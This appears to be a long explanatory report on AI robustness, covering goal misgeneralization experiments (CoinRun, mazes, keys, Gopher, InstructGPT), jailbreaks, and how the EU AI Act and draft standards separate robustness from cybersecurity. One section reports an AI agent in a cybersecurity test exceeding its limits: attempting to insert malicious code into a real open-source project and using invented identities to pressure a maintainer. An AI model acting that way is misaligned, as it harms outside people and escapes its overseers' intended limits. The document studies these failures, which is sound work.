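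Here is an example with invented numbers. The delivery robot moves on a grid, with four possible moves at each step and 100 squares that are equally plausible as its goal. It takes a shortest route to the front door, which is ten steps long. Suppose an agent heading for the door would take this exact route one time in ten, because other routes are equally short, and an agent heading anywhere else would almost never take it. The agent mixture then assigns the route a probability of about 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. A device has a fixed move for each situation. If all ten situations are different and all rule sets are equally plausible, each move has a one in four chance, so the device mixture assigns the route a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The route is therefore roughly a thousand times more probable under the agent mixture. If the recipient was at the gate,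 the reward was also low, and the robot meets the definition.

For a robot wandering about in the snow, the same calculation favors the device explanation instead, because no goal makes the robot's route likely. The failure is therefore one of capability.

The method can also rank goals by multiplying each goal's prior by its likelihood. But if "go to the door" and "go to the doormat" predict the same route equally well, observing that route doesn't change the odds between them, which still depend only on the priors.

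Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated four kinds of path using written rules instead of trained systems, and computed both mixtures for each. The middle columns below give the negative logarithm of each mixture, so a lower number means a better explanation. The last column gives the probability that the path came from an agent.

| Path | Agent mixture (−log) | Device mixture (−log) | Probability of an agent |
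|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start, unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal in its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies the paths correctly, but it needs both conditions to do so. A path to the old position looks as agent-like as a path to the new one, and only the reward shows which goal was intended.

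The grid is much simpler than anything a company would deploy. Langosco and colleagues concede that choosing sensible priors over goals is generally hard and that the computation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments. In their video-game experiments, they proposed a proxy that would explain each program's behaviour and argued from what the program did, without computing the mixtures.

Shah and colleagues offer a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. It adds the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. Suppose the delivery robot drives competently to the door but cannot tell a person from a gatepost. It could satisfy the first definition, but under the second its failure at the gate is a failure of capability. "Capable" here means that people could tune the system to do the task quickly compared with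 teaching it from scratch, for instance with a better prompt or a little extra training. Shah and colleagues call this account of capability provisional.

### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues built their games from Procgen, a collection designed to generate new levels automatically so that programs would learn general skills instead of memorising routes. They trained each program on 100,000 levels, except where they state otherwise, and the failures appeared consistently when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

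The researchers also trained programs on versions of CoinRun in which some levels had the coin in a random place instead of at the far right. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher shares reduced it further. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels in which running to the far right is not the same as fetching the coin. Procgen already varied the obstacles and layouts, but that had not helped because the coin was still always at the far right.

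A program that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The program trained with the coin always at the end reached it slightly more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method, their program earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In their version, training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere.

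CoinRun also gives reason to doubt that a system has a single goal. The program has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. During training, the critic's estimates help to correct the actor. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while the presence of a coin made no significant difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor's behaviour fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", but neither fits "get the coin".

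Another game places a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. In training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training, and enlarged the region step by step. The mouse got better at finding cheese throughout the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since the corner was by then an imperfect guide even in training. The amount of variety a system needs evidently depends on the task, so the figure of 2% of coins in CoinRun is not a general rule.

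In a second maze, the program learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It favoured colour over shape, going for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization if the program was meant to collect lines, but the same behaviour would be a success if it was meant to collect yellow things. The training reward was correct for both goals, so it cannot show which one the designers intended. Before anyone can test for objective robustness, somebody has to write down the intended objective in a way that covers cases that never occurred in training.

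The last game contains keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, while picking up a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The program took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it headed for the row of collected keys displayed in a corner of the screen and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

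This failure is milder than the one in CoinRun, because the program still opens chests and mainly wastes time. It also has a different origin, since the key was a means to the reward rather than something that happened to lie next to it, and keys turn up more often than rewards do. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or that, like the keys, give more frequent signs of progress.

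Goal misgeneralization can arise only under two conditions. There must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it later, and the training must be varied enough for the system to acquire capabilities that carry over to new conditions. The failure therefore requires capability robustness. A robot that gets lost on every unfamiliar street, for example, can't competently pursue any destination there, whether intended or not. The two conditions are not sufficient, however, because a system that meets both may still learn the intended goal.

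### Two examples from language models

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in language models. Their first case involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. In every example, two letters had unknown values, and the computer asked for each before answering. On new sums with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions. With none, as in 6 + 2, it asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt stated that the computer gives the result once all values are known. This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question and then answering. Gopher could do the arithmetic, so this was not a failure of capability.

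The second example is less certain. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that most of its training questions were innocent, so "give an informative answer" fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. But the developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. If those raters would have preferred the advice on theft, the model did what its training rewarded, and the fault lay in the specification. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

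Both models are old, so these mistakes are weak evidence about current models. But the difficulty with InstructGPT is still relevant, because researchers cannot tell from a bad answer alone whether the training feedback was wrong or the model learned the wrong lesson from correct feedback.

Shah and colleagues add that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. Their results, like those of Langosco and colleagues, therefore show that it happens but not how common it is.

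### Can every failure be redescribed as a wrong goal?

The distinction between goal and capability faces a serious objection. If an observer may attribute any goal to a system, some goal will fit whatever the system does. The robot that ended up in a snowdrift, for example, succeeded if its goal was to end up there. No system could then be incompetent, and every failure of robustness would be a failure of objective robustness. In the discussion of *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked whether there were any capability failures that could not be redescribed in this way.

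Measuring competence against the intended objective does not help. A robot stuck in a drift does not behave as if it is heading for a recipient, so its behavioural objective again differs from the intended one.

The comparison of agents and devices answers part of the objection, because a goal counts only if it explains behaviour better than fixed rules do. If the list of goals for the robot's ten moves includes "take exactly this route", a fair list must include a similar goal for each of the 4¹⁰ possible routes. If these goals share the prior equally, each gets about one in a million. The goal that matches the robot's route predicts it with certainty, but after multiplication by its prior it contributes only about one in a million, the same as the device mixture. A goal tailored to the behaviour therefore explains it no better than a description of the behaviour would. This defence depends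 on the priors, though, and an observer who gave a strange goal a high prior could still make the snowdrift look intentional.

Evidence beyond the behaviour itself can also help show whether a system's goal or its ability is at fault. One participant in the *2-D Robustness* discussion pointed to robots that plan by searching for actions that score well on a goal their engineers wrote down. In new terrain, the search often finds only poor plans. The goal is known and the planning is at fault, so it would make little sense to call this a change of goal. With learned systems, researchers can experiment with prompts or extra training. If a few examples restore the intended behaviour, the system probably already had the ability.

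None of this gives a sharp boundary, so it is safer to say that failures lie on a spectrum. At one end the system does nothing coherent, and at the other it skilfully pursues something nobody wanted. Many cases fall in between, but the two ends are still different. An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that goals themselves can be partly wrong. They trained a program to collect apples, and shields against monsters, in short games where monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, after it had destroyed the monsters, it continued to collect more shields and fewer apples than it should have. It still collected some apples, and the researchers place its goal midway between the intended one and a fixed preference for shields.

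A different response, the generalization-focused approach associated with Rohin Shah, puts less weight on goals. Researchers ask whether the system behaves as they want in training, and then whether it behaves acceptably, and never catastrophically, in new conditions. Both questions apply whether the system has a clear plan or runs on a mix of habits. Describing the system as having a goal is useful if it helps predict what the system will do next, whether or not it "really" has that goal.

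This approach avoids the objection, but "acceptable behaviour in new conditions" covers both the stuck robot and the one at the wrong door, which differ in how much harm they can do. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent system can only cause accidents, whereas one that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its capabilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results. A participant in the *2-D Robustness* discussion expected capability failures to fade as models grow and goal failures to get worse. If so, the average of the two could improve while the more dangerous kind increased. It therefore seems sensible to judge systems by their behaviour, as the generalization-focused approach does, but still record whether the system was acting competently when it failed.

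### A misclassified panda

In a well-known example, a classifier mislabels a picture of a panda after someone adds a faint pattern that people don't notice. This is a textbook failure of adversarial robustness, but participants in the *2-D Robustness* discussion disagreed about whether it is also a failure of capability or of objective. One thought it was purely a failure of capability, because a classifier does not search for ways to achieve anything. Another asked why "classify pandas accurately" should not count as the classifier's objective, which would mean it had departed from that objective. A third blamed the training objective, which rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, including faint patterns that no person would use.

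Langosco and colleagues accept that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in systems that learn from labelled examples. Shah and colleagues apply the idea of goals to classifiers, but only if the system performs a non-trivial task almost perfectly in the new conditions. One of their cases, similar to the cow on grass, is a classifier of wolves and huskies that had seen wolves only in snow and called any animal in snow a wolf. It detected snow very well, so "detect snow" is a reasonable description of its goal.

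The panda case has no such obvious description. If the added pattern is a feature that goes with the other label in ordinary photographs, the classifier may be competently detecting patterns that people cannot see, much like the snow detector. If the pattern merely disrupts its calculations, the classifier is more like the robot in the drift. The wrong label is consistent with both explanations, and only an investigation of what the classifier responds to could decide between them. A buyer does not need to settle this question to find out whether attackers can fool the classifier.

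### A jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse. It is an attack, like the sticker on the street sign. But while the sticker damaged the robot's competence, a successful jailbreak leaves the model fluent and well informed, and the model uses those abilities to fulfill the attacker's request.

The definition by Shah and colleagues fits many such cases. The model can refuse, since it refuses the same request in plain words. Under the attack, its behaviour no longer fits "be helpful without causing harm" but does fit "give an informative answer to anything". If its training consistently rewarded refusals, this is goal misgeneralization caused by an adversary. The framework of Langosco and colleagues allows for this, because they list deliberate alteration of the inputs as one way that conditions of use can differ from training.

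A single jailbreak can therefore be a failure of both adversarial robustness and objective robustness. The first term refers to the source of the change, here an attacker, and the second to what failed under it, here the model's pursuit of its intended goal. A developer who records the jailbreak only as a security flaw will know how the attack worked, but may overlook that the model's restraint depended on the wording of the request.

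Some jailbreaks are failures of recognition rather than of objective robustness. When a user draws a forbidden word out of typed characters, the model may answer because it has not connected the drawing with the rule, much like misreading a street sign. To check, a tester could ask the model separately whether the request is harmful. If it answers correctly but still complies with the disguised version, poor recognition is a less convincing explanation.

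### A capable model in a cybersecurity test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, encountered a failure that involved no attacker and no loss of competence. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute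 found no resulting harm.

UK AISI explains the behaviour mainly as persistent pursuit of the task. Whether that makes it a failure of objective robustness depends on how one states the intended objective. The agent kept to the objective if it was "retrieve the hidden data", but dropped part of it if it was "retrieve the data without harming anyone outside the test". The testers had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people or to restrict its use of the internet, because earlier experience had not suggested that a model with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, but the agent sometimes overstepped them even when it had the instructions it needed.

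UK AISI later defined alignment broadly in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), where it means that a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits people have given it. In the incident, the most important limit was one that nobody had stated. A designer who wants to test for objective robustness would have to decide in advance how many such unstated limits belong to the goal.

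The agent might also have mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. In that case, it may have had an acceptable goal and a false belief, which would move the failure towards the capability end of the spectrum. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated replications of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

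These findings make it less plausible that an honest mistake fully explains the behaviour. They do not prove that the model was considering that answer while it was attacking, because it gave the answer to a direct question, not during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

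Calling it goal misgeneralization would also require knowing that the training feedback was right. If training had rewarded the model for solving challenges by any means, the model would have learned what its developers reinforced, and the problem would be a misspecified reward. If training had instead consistently penalised harm to outsiders, the model would have failed to carry that restraint into a new situation. Either kind of training could have led to the same runs in July, so the runs alone are not enough to determine which one took place.

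## How European law and standards separate robustness from cybersecurity

European policymakers at first used "robustness" broadly, to cover attacks, accidents and, in one phrase, whether a system behaves as its designers intended. Between 2019 and 2024 they moved attacks into a separate category, cybersecurity. The binding article on robustness does not include the phrase about intended behaviour.

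### Attacks as a part of robustness

The broad idea comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), non-binding advice from a group of experts. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and one of seven more specific requirements is "technical robustness and safety". That requirement has four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. For the delivery robot, the sticker on the street sign comes under resilience to attack and the snow under reliability, which in the guidelines means working properly across a range of inputs and situations. A robot that stops and calls a human operator when it loses its way has a fallback plan.

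The general description of the requirement is wider than its four parts. PANELFIT, a European research project on data protection, quotes the description in its guidance: developers should build systems that "reliably behave as intended", even if their surroundings change or somebody interacts with them in an adversarial way. Read literally, this includes the failure at the gate, since a robot that drives past the recipient isn't behaving as its company intended. But none of the four parts concerns the goal a system has learned. A developer could check the robot for security holes, breakdowns, mistakes and repeatable results and find nothing wrong, if the recipients in every test were waiting at the front door.

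In its February 2020 White Paper on possible legislation, the Commission still treated resilience to attacks as one part of robustness. Under the heading "robustness and accuracy", it suggested requiring accuracy at every stage of a system's life, reproducible results, an ability to deal with errors and inconsistencies, and resilience to both open attacks and subtler manipulation of data or algorithms. The aim was again that systems should behave reliably as intended.

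### Attacks move to cybersecurity

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 15 of the draft, titled "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", dealt with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. But Recital 50, one of the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law, still described technical robustness as resilience both to a system's own limitations and to malicious actions.

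The final EU AI Act of 2024 keeps the division for high-risk systems, which are those used in certain sensitive areas, such as employment, or built into certain regulated products. General-purpose models have separate duties. Paragraph 1 of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life.

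Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise in the system or in its environment. It suggests redundancy, such as a backup system or a plan for failing safely. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions.

Paragraph 5 requires protection against "unauthorised third parties" who use a system's weak points to change what it does, what it produces or how well it works. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks (which extract secret information) and "model flaws".

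The lawmakers also removed malicious actions from the recital on technical robustness. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act now covers only harmful or undesirable behaviour that results from limitations in the system or its environment, and Recital 76 covers attackers under cybersecurity. However, somebody who searches the Act for "technical robustness" will first find the older meaning in Recital 27, which summarises the seven requirements of 2019. There, the term still includes resilience to people who try to alter a system to use it unlawfully. A lawyer would follow Article 15, because Recital 27 describes non-binding principles and does not change the binding requirements.

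| Text | Where attacks belong | Where accidental errors belong | Wording about what people intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines, 2019 | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Systems "reliably behave as intended" |
| White Paper, 2020 | Robustness and accuracy | Robustness and accuracy | Systems behave reliably as intended |
| Draft AI Act, 2021 | Cybersecurity in Article 15, technical robustness in Recital 50 | Robustness | Levels are appropriate "in the light of their intended purpose" |
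| AI Act, 2024 | Cybersecurity in Article 15, technical robustness in Recital 27 | Robustness | None in Article 15 |

The changes in the last column are substantive. "Behave as intended" sets a requirement for the system's behaviour, whereas "in the light of their intended purpose" only helps to decide how much accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity is enough. The final Article 15 contains neither phrase, although Article 8 makes the intended purpose relevant to all the high-risk requirements. The provider states a product's intended purpose, and that purpose stays the same whatever the system learns to do. For example, a robot sold for delivering parcels to recipients has that purpose even if it has learned to look for front doors.

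### Where the boundary is unclear

According to Nolte and colleagues, Article 15 treats unintentional causes of a drop in performance as a matter of robustness and intentional ones as a matter of cybersecurity. Mud on the delivery robot's camera would come under paragraph 4 if a lorry splashed it there and under paragraph 5 if a vandal smeared it on. The camera's view is equally blocked in both cases, but the provider would still need separate tests because a vandal can pick the worst spot.

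The division also conflicts with an earlier law. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt network and information systems or harm the people who use them. This includes unintended events, such as a flood in a data centre. Nolte and colleagues point out that cybersecurity in this sense is wider than in Article 15(5), which deals with attacks by third parties. A company that uses both definitions could leave accidental failures unhandled if its security staff and its AI team each assume the other is responsible for them.

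Nolte and colleagues also discuss how much resilience is enough, contrasting the "appropriate" level in paragraph 1 with "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. Suppose a tuberculosis classifier misses 4 sick patients in 100 after a change of X-ray machine, and its provider could reduce this to 2 by collecting images from another twenty hospitals. Missing 4 may be an appropriate level for a tool whose results a doctor always checks, but the system isn't as resilient as possible, because the provider could improve it by spending more.

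Article 8 allows providers to take the state of the art into account, which probably keeps "as possible" within reason. Taken literally, the phrase sets no limit, and a provider would oddly have to do more against dust than against hackers, since paragraph 5 requires only technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Providers can't maximise everything in any case, as adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

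Nolte and colleagues also criticise the term "model flaws", which the Act does not define. The other items listed in paragraph 5, which covers cybersecurity, are attacks or the means of carrying them out, but a model can have a flaw that no attacker ever finds. If the term means any defect, the paragraph also covers ordinary errors, and robustness and cybersecurity can no longer be separated by cause.

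The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also hard to apply. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot she pays for has permission to use it, but not in that way. Paragraph 5 covers her only if "unauthorised" can describe what a person does with the system as well as who the person is.

### A wrongly learned goal under Article 15

A hypothetical system recommends employees for promotion, a use that the Act classes as high-risk. Its provider trains it on records from several companies to predict who will do well in a senior post. At all of those companies, the people who later did well had also stayed late at the office, so the system learns to favour long office hours. A new customer then installs it at a firm where half the staff work from home. The system reads every record correctly but recommends people who stay late at the office over better candidates who work from home.

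Nobody has attacked it, so paragraph 5 does not apply. Whether paragraph 4 does depends on what counts as an error, fault or inconsistency.

On a narrow reading, these words refer to something going wrong in the system's operation, and nothing has gone wrong here. The software does what it learned in training, and it produces the same names if the customer enters the same records twice. The suggested remedies also suit breakdowns better than wrong goals. A backup trained on the same records would probably favour the same people. A fail-safe that switches the system off when it detects an anomaly would not find one, because the system always produces a list of recommended employees.

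Recital 75 can support a wider reading of paragraph 4, because it mentions "unexpected situations" and undesirable behaviour caused by a system's limitations, as well as errors and faults. Home working was unexpected for this system, and its dependence on office hours is a limitation. The rule on feedback loops also supports the wider reading, because a system that learns from its own biased outputs is also running as designed, yet paragraph 4 covers it. The paragraph therefore can't be only about breakdowns. But recitals help to interpret the articles and cannot add duties to them. The lawmakers also wrote a separate rule for feedback loops, and one could argue that they would have done the same for wrongly learned goals if they had meant to include them.

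No court has decided which reading is correct, because the duties do not apply yet. The provider might be in breach on either reading, since paragraph 1 requires consistent accuracy throughout the system's life, and accuracy at the new firm is poor. Showing this breach would require measuring accuracy among people who work from home, but not identifying the wrong goal that lowered it. A provider that tests only on more records from office-based companies will still get a good score.

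A system's performance in the legal sense also depends heavily on how the provider describes its use. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. It defines the intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use, according to the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also treats the intended purpose as something the provider determines. If the provider wrote "identifies employees who will succeed in senior posts", the system performs badly at the new firm. If the provider instead wrote "for companies whose staff work on site", the same model making the same poor recommendations is being used outside its intended purpose, and those recommendations are weak evidence of its performance in the legal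 sense.

The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", and Recital 12 adds that these may differ from the system's intended purpose in a specific context. Article 15, however, does not require anyone to find out which objective a system has learned or to compare it with the documented purpose. Article 10, on data, may be more useful here, because it requires training data to reflect the particular setting in which people will use the system. A provider who expected to sell to firms with home workers would have had to consider including such firms in the records.

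### Later dates and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for systems built into regulated products, but the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the sensitive areas the Act lists, such as those used in promotion decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The amending regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than lawmakers expected.

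The Omnibus also took machinery, such as the delivery robot, out of the Act's full high-risk regime (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into the EU's separate machinery law. The uncertainty about wrongly learned goals may carry over with Article 15's wording.

Article 15 does not specify how many errors are too many or which attacks a system must withstand. Providers will find that detail in harmonised standards. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. The original request listed accuracy and robustness as separate items, numbers 6 and 7, according to a StandICT.eu call for experts, *Contribute robustness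 and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*. The Commission's revised request of June 2025 also lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately.

Standards work is furthest along on cybersecurity. CEN/CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282*, which went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, supports Article 15(5). It has sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems listed in that paragraph, from data poisoning to model flaws. It also sets requirements for testing, and those on adversarial testing include a section on what the tester should assume the attacker knows.

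The draft takes a position on several of the unclear points. It follows Recital 76 of the Act in defining cybersecurity for AI systems as protection against malicious third parties, rather than using the wider meaning in the Cybersecurity Act. Its definition of a cybersecurity incident is broader and covers any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, which can include a power cut.

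The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition does not mention an attacker, who appears only in a note about how people use such examples, so a speck of dirt that makes the robot misread a sign would qualify. A phishing page that its makers have heavily cropped might not, because the change isn't small. The draft fills this gap with a separate definition of model evasion, which requires an attacker but does not limit the size of the change. It also defines direct prompt injection, in which an attacker types crafted instructions into a system to make it act contrary to its intended use. This definition applies whether or not the person was authorised to use the system, so it would cover the customer who jailbreaks her own chatbot.

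The draft defines "model flaw", which the Act does not, as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited to compromise" the system's security, reliability or intended behaviour. Its notes add that such flaws can come from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour" and that they exist independently of attacks. The notes fit a wrongly learned goal fairly well, but the definition itself requires that somebody exploit the weakness. If an employee discovered the promotion system's preference for long hours and left her access card in the building overnight, the preference would arguably become a model flaw and a matter for cybersecurity. As long as nobody notices the preference, it only disadvantages people who work from home and does not meet the definition.

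Robustness has no comparable draft. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover it together with accuracy. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry at the German standards institute DIN, describes a project begun in May 2025 in which part 2 of standard 18229 would cover both. The two subjects now appear to have separate parts. StandICT.eu's pages, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, list transparency as part 2 and accuracy as part 4, while DIN lists robustness as part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026. DIN's entry for the 2026 draft of part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", probably a leftover from the earlier plan, although its summary describes transparency.

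The entry for part 5 lists only a title, a number, a start date and the responsible committees, not what the standard will require. One working group is responsible for part 5 and its tests for accidents, and another for the cybersecurity draft and its tests for attacks. Part 5 could also settle in practice what the wording of Article 15(4) leaves open. If it requires only tests with noisy data and broken sensors, a provider could follow it, gain the presumption of compliance, and never look for cases in which the learned goal differs from the intended one.

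### What the Spanish supervisor advises providers to test

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, already offers Spanish companies a non-binding guide on robustness. The guide grew out of a pilot scheme in which companies and authorities worked through the Act together, and AESIA plans to update it to take account of the Omnibus. The December 2025 version lists part 2 of standard 18229 as the future basis for assessing robustness, but that number now seems to be assigned to transparency.

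The guide describes one aim of robustness as preserving the accuracy that a system had in training and testing, especially for new inputs within its domain. AESIA treats cybersecurity as a contribution to robustness, because it protects a system against adversarial attacks that could change its answers. This is closer to the Ethics Guidelines than to Article 15, which separates the two. However, the 2019 Guidelines made reliability a part of technical robustness, while AESIA, citing an international standard on software quality, notes that people often consider robustness a part of reliability.

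AESIA divides robustness into several properties. Two of them, stability and sensitivity, concern how far a system's output may change when its input changes. For example, an AI-controlled insulin pump must keep the dose within the manufacturer's recommended limits.

The guide applies this to a system that detects false complaints, where the worst mistake is to dismiss a true one as false. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false complaints and makes new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a broad Spanish vocabulary. The system should treat the altered versions like the originals.

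The test changes ten random words in a 200-word complaint. It matches neither resistance to attacks nor tolerance of changed conditions, the two usual kinds of robustness, because an attacker would choose which words to change, and a new type of online fraud would introduce far more than ten unfamiliar words.

In its guide, AESIA also cautions that local tests guarantee robustness only for the samples tested. A classifier that still recognises one photograph of a car after a five-degree rotation may fail on another car. AESIA therefore recommends making local tests as extensive as possible.

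Two other properties in the guide relate more closely to a system's goal. Relevance is how much each input influences the output, and AESIA recommends assessing it to confirm that a system's accuracy rests on the correct factors. For the promotion system, this check could reveal how heavily it weighs office hours before any firm installed it. However, the checker would have to know that office hours are the wrong factor, which is harder to recognize at a company where everyone who did well had stayed late. AESIA observes that two models can rely on different factors and both be valid, and suggests resolving disagreements between models by a method such as voting. If all the models learned from the same office-based companies, they might all favor long hours, in which case voting would not correct the error.

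Reachability applies to systems that act in several steps. The tester defines which states the system should reach and which it should avoid, then checks which of them its decisions lead to. For the delivery robot, the state to reach might be "the recipient has the parcel". The test would expose the robot's wrong goal only if the tester included a recipient at the gate.

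## How other governance texts use the word, and where they mention goals

Outside the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, governance texts mostly use "robustness" to mean both resistance to attacks and tolerance of changed conditions. Some describe it broadly enough that it could also cover wrongly learned goals. Texts that explicitly discuss wrong goals usually use another term, such as "misalignment" or "loss of control".

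Several of these texts are general guidance. *Robustness, security and safety* is one of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has circulated a draft standard on using statistics to assess the robustness of neural networks. In the United States, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which the agency is now revising, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists policies to speed up American AI. The Government of Canada (2023) wrote a voluntary code for generative AI that 46 organisations have signed. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, published *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

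Other texts focus on advanced general-purpose models. A European code of practice offers providers of the most capable models a way to meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. Its rules on risk are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an official text that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, has copied online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the scientific evidence for policymakers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out what participants at an international meeting wanted researchers to work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated it after a second meeting.

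| Text | Wording | Attacks | Natural change | The system's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principle | "the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions" | Included | Included | Separate clause on "undesired behaviour" |
| ISO draft | "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | Included | Included | Only if it affects measured performance |
| NIST framework | "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | Mainly under security | Included | Not mentioned |
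| Code of the Government of Canada | "Systems operate as intended" | Included | Included | Included on a literal reading |
| White House plan | "Interpretability, Control, and Robustness" | Included | Unclear | Closer to "control" |
| ITU report | "behaves correctly in the event of unexpected occurrences" | Included | Included | Included on a literal reading |
| EU code (Future of Life Institute copy) | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Included | Separate: "lack of performance reliability" | Separate: "misalignment with human intent" |
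| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "making safeguards more robust against attempts to undermine them" | Included | Separate: reliability | Separate: misalignment and loss of control |
| *The Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | "even in novel contexts" | Included | Included in testing | Mostly under specification |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | "continue to behave as intended" | Included | Included | Included on a literal reading |

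### Attacks and accidents under one heading

The OECD explains robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. A sticker on a street sign and snow are both adverse conditions in this sense. It is less clear whether the definition covers the recipient at the garden gate, because a person standing there in fine weather is an adverse condition only for a robot that has learned to look for front doors.

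The principle would still apply to that robot, because it also requires systems to function appropriately in normal use. Under a separate clause, people should be able to override, repair or take out of service safely any system that causes undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. It applies whatever the cause, so the company would not have to decide whether its robot had a wrong goal or a bad map, but somebody would have to notice the behaviour first. The OECD also recommends traceability, which includes keeping records of where a system's data came from and how developers cleaned it. Such records might show that every delivery in the robot's training had ended at a front door.

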